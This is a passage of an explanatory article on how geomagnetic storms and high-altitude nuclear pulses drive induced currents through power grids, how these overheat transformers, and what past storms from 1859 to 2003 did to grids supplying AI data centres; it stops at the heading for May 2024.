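# Solar storms, nuclear electromagnetic pulses and the power supply of AI: transformer damage and recovery time

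## Solar storms, nuclear pulses and the grid behind AI data centres

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that usually follows an eruption on the Sun. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth disturbs the same field for a much shorter time. Either event induces electric fields at the ground, which push unwanted currents through long power lines and the transformers at their ends. Engineers broadly agree that a severe enough event could black out a region, but they disagree about whether it would also destroy large numbers of transformers, which manufacturers build to order and utilities cannot replace quickly. AI models run in data centres, most of which take their power from the public grid.

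### From the Sun to the power line

The Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, consists of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of this plasma that breaks away into space. According to *Coronal Mass Ejections*, an explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the more explosive ones start when magnetic fields low in the corona twist into ropes, build up stress and then realign into a less tense shape. This releases energy that throws out the plasma and typically sets off a solar flare. A cloud can contain billions of tons of material, carries its own magnetic field, and travels at speeds from under 250 to nearly 3,000 kilometres per second.

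If the cloud reaches the Earth, its effect depends heavily on which way its magnetic field points. The Earth's field points north on the side that faces the Sun. A southward field in the cloud can link up with it, and energy then flows efficiently from the solar wind into the magnetosphere, the region of space that the Earth's field dominates. NOAA's *Geomagnetic Storms* defines a storm by this efficient exchange of energy. The field in most clouds changes direction as they pass, so nearly every cloud that hits will favour a storm at some point. Intense storms occur when the southward field is strong and lasts a long time.

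The energy drives large electric currents through the upper atmosphere. As these currents change, they change the magnetic field at the ground, which induces an electric field called the geoelectric field, measured in volts per kilometre. It is stronger where the magnetic field changes faster and where the rock below conducts electricity poorly.

A field of a few volts per kilometre would do nothing to a household appliance, but the voltage adds up over a long transmission line. A field of 2 volts per kilometre along a 150-kilometre line produces 300 volts, which is tiny beside the hundreds of thousands of volts the line normally carries. But the transformers at both ends are connected to earth, so the line and the ground form a closed loop. If the loop has a resistance of 3 ohms, 100 amperes flow around it. This geomagnetically induced current (GIC) changes direction so slowly, compared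 with the 50 or 60 cycles per second of ordinary grid power, that a transformer responds to it almost as it would to direct current.

### How forecasters grade a storm

NOAA grades storms from G1 to G5 based on Kp, an index of global magnetic disturbance that runs from 0 to 9. The table gives the effects NOAA lists for power systems. The "protection devices" and "protection systems" in it are protective relays, which detect faults and disconnect lines or transformers.

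| Level | Kp | Average frequency per 11-year solar cycle | Possible effects on power systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, minor | 5 | 1,700 (on 900 days) | Weak fluctuations |
| G2, moderate | 6 | 600 (on 360 days) | Voltage alarms at high latitudes; transformer damage if the storm is long |
| G3, strong | 7 | 200 (on 130 days) | Voltage corrections; false alarms on some protection devices |
| G4, severe | 8, including 9- | 100 (on 60 days) | Widespread voltage control problems; some protective systems disconnect key equipment by mistake |
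| G5, extreme | 9 | 4 (on 4 days) | Widespread voltage control and protection problems; collapse of some grids; transformer damage |

NOAA's geomagnetic storm scale dates from 1999 and is under review, according to *Geomagnetic Disturbance*, a hazard profile from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR). NOAA wanted a scale simple enough for forecasters to apply in real time, and it accepted some imprecision to get one. It notes that a storm's grade doesn't account for duration or timing, and that Kp is published only every three hours. Duration matters a good deal for transformers because they take time to heat up. Kp is also a worldwide figure, while the geoelectric field varies from one district to the next.

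The bigger problem for assessing catastrophic damage is that the Kp scale stops at 9. Conditions in the top category, G5, occur on about four days in each solar cycle, so the label covers storms that arrive every few years as well as the far rarer ones that worry planners. Engineers therefore describe extreme storms by their return period, the average time between storms of at least a given strength. A 100-year storm has about a 1% chance of occurring in any one year, or nearly 10% over a decade.

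### How much warning there is

Warning comes in two stages. In the first, telescopes that block out the Sun's bright disc show a cloud as it leaves, and forecasters use the images to estimate its size, speed and direction. The fastest clouds arrive in 15 to 18 hours, and slower ones take several days. The images do not reliably show the direction of the magnetic field inside the cloud. In *Understanding space weather to shield society* (2015), an international road map, Schrijver, Kauristie and colleagues put this gap first in their research plan and called for forecasts of the magnetic structure more than 12 hours ahead.

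Confirmation comes from spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, on the sunward side. When the shock ahead of the cloud passes them, they measure a jump in the density, speed and magnetic field of the solar wind. According to NOAA, this often gives 15 to 60 minutes of warning.

A storm in October 2024 shows how the two stages fit together. Forecasters had already issued a watch for a G4 storm when the cloud reached the spacecraft at nearly 1.5 million miles per hour, or about 670 kilometres per second. They then issued a warning for G3 or greater and kept the G4 watch in force while they studied the cloud's structure to judge how strong the storm would become, according to NOAA's *CME Arrival at Earth has Occurred and Warnings have been Issued* (2024). At that speed, a cloud takes roughly 37 minutes to travel from the spacecraft to the Earth. Faster clouds are more dangerous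 and leave less time.

### The three phases of a nuclear pulse

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electric and magnetic fields strong enough to disturb or damage electrical equipment. Grid planners are most concerned about high-altitude EMP (HEMP), which comes from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth and reaches a very wide area of ground. It has three phases. Randy Horton of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with electricity companies, set out their strength and effects in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019).

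E1 comes almost at once. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, making them radiate a very sharp pulse. Horton gives a peak of 50,000 volts per metre at the worst place on the ground, with a rise time of 2.5 billionths of a second. Cables act as aerials and carry the surge into connected equipment, and the pulse also strikes equipment directly. E1 can damage electronics, including the digital relays and controls in substations, and the surge can spark across insulation.

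E2 is weaker, at about 100 volts per metre, and resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike. EPRI expects it to have no effect on the transmission system.

E3 is the slow part of a nuclear pulse. The hot, electrically charged debris of the explosion pushes the Earth's magnetic field out of shape, and heated layers of the upper atmosphere then move through that field. This produces a geoelectric field at the ground, which Horton puts at tens of volts per kilometre in the worst place. Like a solar storm, it drives GIC through power lines and their earthed transformers. E3 can produce a stronger field than a severe solar storm, but it lasts for minutes, whereas a storm can last a day or more.

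Solar storms have no equivalent of E1. Their magnetic changes take at least seconds, so the electric field they induce is too weak to harm a short piece of equipment. A field of 30 volts per kilometre puts 3 volts across a 100-metre cable and 6,000 volts along a 200-kilometre line. E1's peak field is more than a million times stronger, so a few metres of wire can collect a damaging surge. A solar storm therefore threatens the long-distance grid but leaves relays and computers physically unharmed. A nuclear pulse could damage the relays first and then load the transformers they protect.

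### From the power station to the data centre

Generators in a power station typically produce electricity at a few tens of thousands of volts or less. A transformer beside the station raises this to several hundred thousand volts for transmission, which reduces the power lost as heat in the lines. That loss grows with the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current tenfold and the loss a hundredfold. Nearer the customer, transformers at substations lower the voltage again in steps. A large data centre often has its own substation, from which power passes through further transformers, switchgear and batteries to the racks of computers.

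A transformer consists of copper windings around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core first one way and then the other, and the changing magnetism induces a voltage in the other winding. The ratio of turns in the two windings sets the ratio of the voltages. Steady direct current induces no voltage in the other winding, but it does magnetise the core. Geomagnetically induced current (GIC) is nearly direct, and enough of it will saturate the core during half of each cycle. This half-cycle saturation overheats parts of the transformer.

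A large power transformer is usually defined as one rated at 100 megavolt-amperes or more, enough to carry roughly 100 megawatts. These transformers link parts of the high-voltage grid, and each is custom-built for its site. A campus that draws 1,000 megawatts needs ten transformers of the minimum size, or a few much bigger ones, for the last step of its supply, and it depends on others upstream.

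A grid also needs reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work but holds up the voltage. Saturated transformers consume a lot of it. If the supply runs short, voltage falls across a region, relays disconnect lines and generators, and the grid shuts down. This is called voltage collapse, and it can happen without lasting damage to any equipment. Operators must then carry out a black start, in which they start the few generators that don't need outside power and rebuild the grid from there.

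Data centres have backup power for the first hours or days of such an outage. Some developers are also building their own gas-fired generation, mostly because new grid connections are slow. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plant may power data centres by 2030. It also finds that, to be reliable, such a site must build 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, and that most data centres still prefer a grid connection.

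### How much electricity data centres use, and where

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025 and expects them to consume about 950 in 2030, around 3% of global demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* cites the IEA's figure of 28,200 terawatt-hours for total consumption in 2025, which puts data centres' share that year at about 1.7%. Consumption by AI-focused data centres is growing much faster, rising 50% in 2025 compared with 17% for data centres as a whole.

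The United States is far more exposed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimate that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects a share of 11.8% by 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%, based on shipments of computer equipment. EPRI's figures are similar, although they are based on construction projects and include cryptocurrency mining. Its report *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) gives 4% to 5% today and 9% to 17% by 2030.

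National averages hide how tightly data centres cluster, and Northern Virginia is the extreme case. The area covered by the utility Dominion Energy has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) shows the effect on the area's grid, where the winter peak reached 25,413 megawatts in 2025–26, 45% higher than six years before. Data centres bought 28% of the electricity that Dominion's Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026). Seven of Dominion's 54 data-centre customers accounted for 72% of data-centre demand in the year to date, according to Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025).

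Data centres' share of Oregon's electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, but EPRI's brief lists Virginia as the only state above 20% today. The disagreement is hard to settle because no federal agency counts data centres' electricity use separately. A Harvard-led study that Fortune describes covered only the very largest sites its researchers could verify, and these used the equivalent of 18.6% of electricity sales in Oregon, 15.5% in Virginia and 13.1% in Iowa. Blanford and colleagues expect Virginia's share to reach 39% to 57% by 2030.

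Because of this clustering, a regional blackout could remove much more computing than one would expect from the national percentages. Solar storms can affect these states too. According to NOAA's scale, aurora, a rough sign of how far a storm's disturbance extends, has been seen as far south as Illinois and Oregon in G3 storms and Alabama in G4 storms.

### Where the experts part

The main dispute is over how much equipment a severe event would destroy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *Electromagnetic Pulse and Geomagnetic Disturbance* that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack may permanently damage or disable large sections of the national grid, and that an extreme solar storm may do "widespread and long-lasting damage" to power systems. Horton, reporting on a three-year Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) project with 63 US utilities,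 finds that E3, the slow final phase of a HEMP, is unlikely to cause widespread damage to large power transformers, though it could cause regional voltage collapse.

CISA's "may" and EPRI's "unlikely" can both be true, and there is little evidence to decide between them. CISA acknowledges that extreme solar storms are too rare to provide much data for prediction. Modellers therefore have to assume a fragility curve, a formula for the probability that a transformer fails at a given geomagnetically induced current, and small changes in that curve can turn a handful of losses into hundreds. Damage also depends on when the voltage collapses. An early collapse makes relays disconnect the lines, which stops the current through the transformers, whereas a grid that stays up longer keeps supplying customers while its transformers continue to heat.

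The other dispute is over how long the power would stay off. Québec got most of its supply back within about nine hours of the 1989 solar storm, and EPRI expects recovery from E3 to resemble that from past blackouts, provided utilities have protected their substations against E1. If relays and controls have failed across a region, crews must repair or bypass them before a black start can finish. If large transformers have failed too, recovery time depends on the supply of spares, how quickly factories can build replacements and whether operators can route power around the failed units. A grid can often run without a few transformers, but a data centre whose only substation has lost its transformers may remain without power long after the surrounding towns have theirs back.

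## How induced currents overheat transformers and destabilise grids

An induced current can overheat a transformer in minutes, and it can help to lower the voltage across a whole region, sometimes within seconds. The size of the current depends on the storm, the rock under the power lines and the layout of the grid.

### From the magnetic field to the current

A change in the magnetic field at the ground induces currents in the rock below, and these currents create a magnetic field that opposes the change. The change penetrates much deeper in resistive rock than in conductive rock, where strong currents near the surface cancel most of it. The voltage around a loop depends on how quickly the magnetic flux through the loop changes, and a deeper change involves more flux, so the electric field at the surface is stronger over resistive rock.

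For uniform rock, the result is simple enough to work out by hand:

E ≈ 0.0022 × B × √(ρ/T)

E is the geoelectric field in volts per kilometre, B is the size of the magnetic swing in nanotesla, ρ is the rock's resistivity in ohm-metres, and T is the time in seconds before the swing repeats. A swing of 500 nanotesla (about 1% of the Earth's field) that repeats every five minutes induces roughly 0.6 volts per kilometre over rock of 100 ohm-metres and 2 volts per kilometre over rock of 1,000 ohm-metres.

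The ground's electrical resistivity varies with depth and location. Blake, Gallagher and colleagues (2016), in *Geomagnetically Induced Currents in the Irish Power Network during Geomagnetic Storms*, mapped Irish resistivity down to 200 kilometres using more than 750 survey sites, then simulated the grid in five storms. In the largest storm, the electric field peaked at 3.8 volts per kilometre with the mapped resistivity and 1.46 with uniform resistivity, but the peak currents were similar, at 23 and 25.8 amperes respectively. This is probably because the current in a power line depends on the field along its whole length, so a short stretch of very strong field contributes little.

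The 150-kilometre line described earlier, with 300 volts across a loop of 3 ohms, carries 100 amperes, or about 33 in each of its three phase wires. A longer line carries more current, but the increase is less than proportional to its length because the wires' resistance also grows. If the wires account for 1.8 of the 3 ohms, a line twice as long would have 600 volts across 4.8 ohms and carry 125 amperes, a quarter more.

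The current also needs a path into the ground at each end. A transformer provides one if its high-voltage windings meet at an earthed point, the neutral, as they usually do on transmission grids. Windings connected in a closed triangle, or delta, provide no path. Capacitors in series with a line also block the current.

Engineers quote GIC either as the total current in the neutral or as the current per phase, which is a third of that total. This threefold difference matters when comparing a test with a safety threshold.

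### Half-cycle saturation

A transformer's core works close to the magnetic limit of its steel. In a pair of Finnish transformers, the flux density in the core's main limbs peaks at about 1.67 tesla in normal service, and such steel typically saturates at about 2 tesla (Zirka, Moroz and colleagues, *Simplified models of three-phase, five-limb transformer for studying GIC effects*). Below saturation, magnetising the core takes very little current, 10 amperes or less even for a large transformer (Kirkham, Makarov and colleagues, 2011, *Geomagnetic Storms and Long-Term Impacts on Power Systems*).

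GIC pushes the flux steadily in one direction. The offset grows over successive cycles until the peaks on one side pass the saturation limit. The steel can then carry hardly any more flux, so the magnetising current rises sharply for part of each cycle. The offset stops growing once the magnetising current, averaged over a full cycle, equals the GIC.

The spikes in magnetising current are far larger than the GIC that causes them. During a 1979 storm, engineers at BC Hydro, the electricity company of British Columbia, measured up to 10 amperes of GIC per phase at a bank of 500-kilovolt transformers. In their modelling, which Kirkham and colleagues summarise, the magnetising current rose from 0.32 to 35 amperes, with peaks of up to 150.

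How easily a core saturates depends on its shape. A three-phase transformer with a three-limb core has one limb per phase, and GIC pushes the flux the same way in all three. The extra flux has no spare limb to return through, so it has to cross the oil and the tank, which carry it poorly, and the offset stays small. A five-limb core is more vulnerable because its two outer limbs give the flux an easy way back. A single-phase transformer is also vulnerable because its core is a closed loop of steel.

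Before testing two transformers, engineers at the Norwegian grid operator Statnett and the manufacturer Hitachi Energy calculated that the one with a five-limb core would start to saturate at under 10 amperes in the neutral, and the one with a three-limb core at somewhere between 50 and 200 (Kleivi, Ohnstad and colleagues, *On-site GIC withstand experiment on a 1000 MVA 3-limb autotransformer*). In New Zealand, however, Subritzky, Lapthorn and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller three-limb transformer began to saturate at about 20 amperes (*High Voltage DC Active Current Injection to Simulate Geomagnetically Induced Currents*).

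### Heat inside the transformer

When the core saturates, some of its magnetic flux leaks into the surrounding metal. The core is made of thin insulated steel sheets, which keep stray currents small, but the tie plates, which run alongside the limbs and help hold the core together, are solid steel. Flux that enters the plates drives eddy currents that heat them. The current spikes and stray flux also heat the windings. In transformers with a delta winding, the phases saturate at different moments, which leaves a net voltage that drives current round the delta and adds more heat.

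Excess heat harms transformers by damaging their insulation. High temperatures age the paper around the copper faster, and a very hot surface can form gas bubbles in the oil. The bubbles make the oil a weaker insulator, so the voltage can break through it and destroy the transformer. Because ageing accumulates, damage is hard to attribute. Blake and colleagues note that countries that had paid little attention to GIC may have lost transformers to it and blamed something else.

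Transformers take time to heat up, so a brief spike in a storm's current does much less harm than a smaller current that persists. In a calculation for a 250-megavolt-ampere transformer in IEEE Electrification Magazine (2015), the temperature of the windings' hottest points levels off about 30 minutes after direct current begins to flow. Tie plates respond somewhat faster. The *Transformer Thermal Impact Assessment White Paper* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid, gives an example of how current and duration trade off. For one transformer at full load, 255 amperes per phase for two minutes is equivalent to 180 amperes for five.

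### How the voltage collapses

The spikes also affect everything connected to the transformer. Because they lag the voltage by a quarter of a cycle, the transformer draws reactive power. In a Finnish field test, each of two 400-megavolt-ampere transformers drew 55 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (megavars) with 200 amperes in its neutral.

A grid can meet one saturated transformer's demand for reactive power, but a storm saturates many transformers at once. A hundred transformers drawing 55 megavars each would need 5,500 megavars, roughly as much as a dozen 1,000-megawatt generators can supply while running at full output. Distant generators may be of little help, because sending reactive power over long distances lowers the voltage along the line.

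Estimates of this demand are still uncertain, which makes simulations of voltage collapse uncertain too. Feng, Rodger and colleagues (2026), in *Geomagnetically Induced Currents, Transformer Harmonics, and Reactive Power Impacts*, analysed eight episodes of high GIC at a single-phase 220-kilovolt transformer in New Zealand. The transformer drew about 0.115 megavars per ampere, two to three times as much as a three-limb transformer beside it. Models predict about 0.4 megavars per ampere for single-phase transformers at 500 kilovolts, but Feng and colleagues stress that there are few measurements to check them against.

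Harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid's frequency, make the shortage worse. The one-sided spikes produce a lot of them, including even-numbered multiples that a healthy grid barely contains. Capacitor banks and similar equipment supply reactive power to hold up the voltage, but they also draw harmonic current. Their protective relays can respond to this current as if it were a fault and disconnect the equipment when the grid needs it most. Relays on power lines can also trip this way. In the 1979 storm, harmonics tripped a BC Hydro line twice, and the company later added a filter to the relay responsible.

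Once several of these devices drop out, the grid can collapse quickly. In Québec in 1989, a province-wide blackout came about 75 seconds after the first disconnection.

### Why a blackout can spare the transformers

Saturation requires both the GIC and the normal alternating voltage. Disconnecting a line stops its GIC, and when the whole grid loses power the alternating voltage disappears too, so the transformers can cool. Since tie plates take several minutes to reach their peak temperature, a fast grid collapse can end the heating before it becomes dangerous.

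Kirkham and colleagues attribute the lack of GIC-induced transformer failures in Québec to the relays working as intended. The blackout still damaged some equipment, because disconnecting the lines caused overvoltages. In New Jersey the grid kept running through the same storm, but a large transformer at a nuclear power station failed.

This has led some engineers to suggest using blackouts as protection. Kirkham and colleagues recommend that utilities consider relays that disconnect a transformer or line once its GIC or harmonics reach a dangerous level. Customers might then have more short blackouts but a much lower risk of a very long one. But each disconnected line shifts its load and some of its GIC onto others, so a badly chosen relay setting could start the cascade that operators are trying to avoid. Kirkham and colleagues treat cost and unintended consequences as open questions.

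The alternative is to make the grid less likely to collapse, for instance by adding equipment that supplies reactive power. Owners then need a way to detect overheating in the transformers that stay in service.

### What makes a transformer vulnerable

Some transformer designs can withstand several times as much current as others. A manufacturer's curve that NERC reproduces shows one large single-phase transformer withstanding 900 amperes per phase for two minutes before its tie plate reaches 180 °C. The transformer in NERC's earlier example reaches the same limit at 255 amperes per phase.

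A heavily loaded transformer is already hotter when induced currents begin to heat it. In another NERC calculation, a storm heats a transformer to a peak of 186 °C at full load and 165 °C at 75% load. Operators who have some warning can therefore protect transformers by reducing the power that flows through them, if the rest of the grid can do without it. They have less room to do this when supplying a data-centre campus that draws nearly constant power than when supplying a city at night.

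Old paper insulation, moisture and dissolved gas all lower the temperature a transformer can safely reach, so an owner might limit such a transformer to 160 °C when a new one could accept 200 °C. In NERC's example, the fully loaded transformer stays above 160 °C for about 22 minutes.

Girgis, Vedante and Burden, engineers at the transformer manufacturer ABB, assessed 1,593 American transformers on the part of the grid that runs at 500 kilovolts or more. On design alone, they put two-thirds in the category most susceptible to damaging heat. When they also accounted for the GIC expected at each site, the share at high risk fell to about one in eight, or 198 transformers.

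The drop from two-thirds to one-eighth comes entirely from geography, so it depends on the accuracy of the maps of expected GIC. If an extreme storm brought strong fields to places where those maps show low GIC, many more of the weak designs would be at risk. ABB also had a commercial interest in showing that its products are sturdy, and the paper aims to rebut an earlier claim that 70% of large transformers would overheat. Still, a manufacturer has design records that outside modellers lack, and the study covers more than 600 designs.

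### The 75-ampere threshold

American rules require owners to study the heating of a large transformer if its GIC would reach 75 amperes per phase in NERC's benchmark storm, a model of a once-in-a-century event. That corresponds to 225 amperes in the neutral of a transformer with separate windings. NERC chose 75 amperes as a level below which a detailed study would not be worth the effort, though readers of risk studies sometimes mistake it for the point at which transformers fail.

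NERC's *Screening Criterion for Transformer Thermal Impact Assessment White Paper* (2017) gives the reasoning. NERC applied the benchmark storm to three thermal models based on measurements and kept the hottest result. It assumed that a full load had already heated the oil to 80 °C. The table gives some of these upper bounds for metal parts.

| Peak GIC per phase (amperes) | Hottest metal, upper bound (°C) |
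|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 30 | 139 |
| 50 | 157 |
| 75 | 172 |
| 100 | 182 |
| 130 | 193 |
| 150 | 213 |
| 200 | 247 |

A guide by the engineering society IEEE sets the usual limit for a short emergency at 200 °C. At 75 amperes the metal stays 28 °C below this limit, and the upper bound doesn't cross it until between 130 and 140 amperes. Above the limit, insulation ages faster and gas bubbles may form, but a transformer in good condition may well survive both.

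The threshold also has weak points. One of the three models is based on measurements at a few amperes per phase, which NERC extrapolated linearly to much higher currents. NERC considers this very conservative, because heating in tie plates tends to level off as they saturate. NERC also derived the threshold from single-phase transformers but applies it to all types. Three-limb transformers should have more margin, but NERC says nobody knows how much.

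A failure in New Zealand is harder to reconcile with the threshold. Feng and colleagues report that a single-phase transformer in Dunedin failed in a 2001 storm that sent an estimated 100 amperes through its neutral, or about 33 amperes per phase, which is less than half the threshold. One failure cannot show how much was due to heat and how much to an existing weakness, but it is a good reason to take seriously NERC's advice that owners may want to study old or worn transformers at lower currents.

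The threshold also explains some of the alarming numbers in studies of nuclear pulses. In EPRI's simulation of E3, the slow phase of a nuclear pulse, induced currents exceeded 75 amperes per phase in hundreds to thousands of American transformers, but only 3 to 14 were at risk of heat damage (Horton, 2019, *Perspectives on Protecting the Electric Grid from an Electromagnetic Pulse*).

### Tests with direct current

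Engineers can test how much current a transformer can take by injecting direct current into it and measuring its temperature. Few have done so, because a saturated transformer draws more reactive power than a factory's test generators can supply. The test must therefore be done on a live grid, which puts expensive equipment at risk.

The best-instrumented test took place in Norway. Statnett and Hitachi Energy built two 420-kilovolt transformers with more than 60 temperature sensors in each. One was a three-limb unit rated at 1,000 megavolt-amperes, and the other was a five-limb unit rated at 300. The engineers connected both to the same busbar and placed a small, 18-kilowatt direct-current source between their neutrals. The current ran up through one transformer, along the busbar and down through the other. Capacitors between the neutrals and the ground kept it from leaking into the rest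 of the grid. The engineers raised the current in steps to 200 amperes and held each step for 20 to 35 minutes.

In *On-site GIC Withstands Largest Experiment with Statnett on a 1,000 MVA Autotransformer*, Bonmann, Carrander and colleagues report that the tie plates, the hottest critical parts, reached 130 °C in the five-limb transformer and 115 °C in the three-limb one. The plates took about five minutes to respond, and their heating showed clear signs of levelling off. Bonmann and colleagues conclude that transformers of these designs can take 200 amperes in the neutral for several tens of minutes without damage.

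Two older sets of tests gave similar results. The Finnish grid operator Fingrid tested two five-limb transformers, using a welding generator as the current source, and also reached 200 amperes. Lahtinen and Elovaara (2002) concluded in *GIC occurrences and GIC test for 400 kV system transformer* that the transformers may tolerate very high direct currents for as long as storms typically last. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electricity company, ran experiments after its 1989 blackout and found large transformers much more tolerant than it had expected. It too identified the tie plate as the most vulnerable part, and noted that manufacturers could make the plate from non-magnetic material.

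These results are good evidence that moderate GIC does not quickly destroy a sound transformer, but much weaker evidence about an extreme storm. The 200 amperes in the Norwegian and Finnish neutrals amounts to 67 per phase, below NERC's threshold for starting a study. The effects of 150 or 300 amperes per phase still have to be estimated by calculation, and Bonmann and colleagues say engineers need to check higher currents and other cooling designs by simulation.

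Another limitation of these tests is that the Finnish transformers carried no load and the Norwegian ones apparently carried little or none. A fully loaded transformer on a hot day starts with its oil at about 80 °C, so the same current could heat its tie plates well above 130 °C. The Norwegian transformers were also new, and their designers knew in advance what conditions they would face. A 40-year-old transformer with brittle paper insulation might respond differently, but utilities are reluctant to test transformers they still need.

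The New Zealand test used transformers in everyday service. In January 2023, Subritzky and colleagues used the high-voltage direct-current link between the country's two main islands to push current into the ground at a substation near Wellington. Some of it passed through two three-limb transformers rated at 216 megavolt-amperes. They made six injections over nine days, each lasting one to two hours. The ground current peaked at 621 amperes, of which only 35 flowed through a transformer. Harmonics, noise and vibration rose clearly. Reactive power rose from about 20 megavars to 25 before easing, although other equipment at the site probably caused some of that variation.

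The researchers did not report temperatures inside the transformers, so the test provides little evidence about damage. Its currents were also modest. In the storm of May 2024, a similar transformer in Dunedin carried 113 amperes, more than three times the highest current in the experiment.

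## What solar storms have done to power grids so far

Past solar storms are the only direct evidence of how a whole grid, including its relays, operators and oldest equipment, responds to a storm, because engineers can inject current into only one or two transformers at a time.

### 1859 and 1921

The storm of September 1859, often called the Carrington event after an astronomer who saw the preceding flare, struck before power grids existed. It disrupted telegraph networks worldwide, and operators reported sparking equipment (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026, *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*). Many telegraph lines used the ground as their return path, so the geoelectric field drove current through them much as it does through transmission lines today.

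Another great storm, in May 1921, disrupted telegraphs again, and a telephone exchange in Sweden burned down. Electricity companies existed by then, but most supplied a town or district over short lines, along which little voltage could build up. These storms are therefore good evidence that strong fields can cover large areas, but no evidence of how large transformers would respond.

### March 1989

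Hydro-Québec's grid was unusually exposed to GIC. Two corridors of 735-kilovolt lines, each about 1,000 kilometres long, joined its main power stations to Montréal and Québec City, and most of the northern region sits on rock that conducts poorly. The company relied on static compensators, which adjust reactive power automatically, to maintain the voltage over such distances.

Béland, of Hydro-Québec's research institute, and Small, of New Zealand's grid operator Transpower, describe the collapse in *Space Weather Effects on Power Transmission Systems*. On the evening of 12 March, operators corrected several voltage disturbances. At 2:45 the next morning, all seven compensators on the corridor from the James Bay power stations tripped in less than a minute. The James Bay stations separated from the grid eight seconds later, and the Churchill Falls station followed six seconds after that.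 The rest of the network collapsed within 20 seconds. These intervals add up to at most about 90 seconds, the figure Verma and colleagues give. Other accounts put the time at about 75 seconds.

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989* reproduces a statement Hydro-Québec issued two days after the 1989 blackout. According to the statement, the loss of the James Bay lines removed 9,450 megawatts of generation, or 44% of the load of about 21,350 megawatts at the time. More than six million people lost power.

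Restoration took more than nine hours, partly because the blackout had put essential equipment on the James Bay network out of service. The company bought power from neighbouring systems and used electricity that it normally exported. The whole generating and transmission system was running again by noon, but 17% of customers still had no power. Local distribution circuits had failed under the combined demand of a Monday morning and homes that had gone hours without heating.

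The physical damage was modest. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 6.5 million US dollars for damaged equipment and 13.2 million for repairs in total. Engineers who examined the compensators afterwards found that the underlying fault was protection set to trip too easily.

Hydro-Québec raised those limits. During a geomagnetic alert it now blocks the trip, so the protection only sounds an alarm. It also cuts the maximum power on its main lines by 10% in a strong storm. By 1996 it had added series capacitors, which block GIC, to several lines, although it had planned them before the blackout for other reasons. Béland and Small conclude that the main network can now "operate correctly during any realistic geomagnetic storm", but their evidence is thin. Voltage distortion exceeded 10%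 in earlier storms and was lower in the storms of 1998 to 2001, but they concede that it is difficult to draw a firm conclusion.

According to a timeline presented to the US National Academies, a second solar cloud set off the disturbance that blacked out Québec. The main effects in Europe and the United States came later in the day, as the zone of auroral activity expanded. These included damage to a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The transformer stayed in service through the storm, and the damage was discovered only in the following days, when tests found gas in its oil.

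One damaged transformer is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate reliably. The March 1989 storm is the most studied of all solar storms, but Boteler (2019) writes in *A 21st Century View of the March 1989 Magnetic Storm* that the story of what happened is "far from complete".

### The failures of 2001 and 2003

New Zealand had never recorded geomagnetically induced currents (GIC) on its grid before November 2001, when alarms sounded across the South Island. Operators first suspected a fault on the direct-current link between the islands. After 15 to 20 minutes they thought of a solar storm, and a NOAA warning they found on the internet confirmed it. By then a static compensator in Christchurch had tripped, and so had the Dunedin transformer that failed with an estimated 100 amperes in its neutral.

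Béland and Small doubt that heat from the storm was enough to destroy that transformer. It failed within a minute of the current's arrival, too quickly for saturation to create a dangerous hot spot. They think it was probably close to failure already. Almost a year later, a nearby electrical fault destroyed another phase of the same transformer in a similar way. The case is therefore weaker evidence against NERC's 75-ampere threshold than the failure of a sound transformer at the same current would be, but it shows that a storm can destroy equipment that is already worn.

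The solar storms of late October 2003 caused a blackout in Malmö, in southern Sweden. About 50,000 customers lost power for less than an hour after a relay that was too sensitive to harmonics disconnected a 130-kilovolt line. Engineers are confident of this explanation because the line disconnected during a burst of magnetic activity and the relay's fault was known and specific. The failure was of the same kind as the one in Québec, but much smaller.

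The storms' role is harder to judge in South Africa, where several large transformers failed or were taken out of service damaged in the following months. Trevor Gaunt, an engineer at the University of Cape Town, and his co-author Coetzee argued in 2007 that the storms had started the damage. Levels of dissolved gas in the transformers' oil had begun to rise soon after the storms, a sign of overheating or sparking inside. Gaunt and Coetzee proposed that GIC damaged patches of the paper insulation, and that ordinary loading then worsened the damage until the transformers failed.

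The storms probably contributed to the failures, though nobody has shown that they were the main cause. The mechanism is sound, and several transformers showed the change at around the same time. But gas shows only that something inside a transformer is degrading, and the transformers ran normally for weeks or months between the storms and the failures. Large transformers also fail without storms, so the number of failures means little unless we know how many would have happened anyway.

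If Gaunt and Coetzee are right, utilities outside the polar regions face more risk than they had assumed. *Immediate and delayed responses of power lines and transformers* (Švanda, Mourenas and colleagues, 2020) reports modelled currents of up to about 60 amperes in the Czech grid during the same storms, so some current does reach the middle latitudes.

### May 2024: what the grids measured

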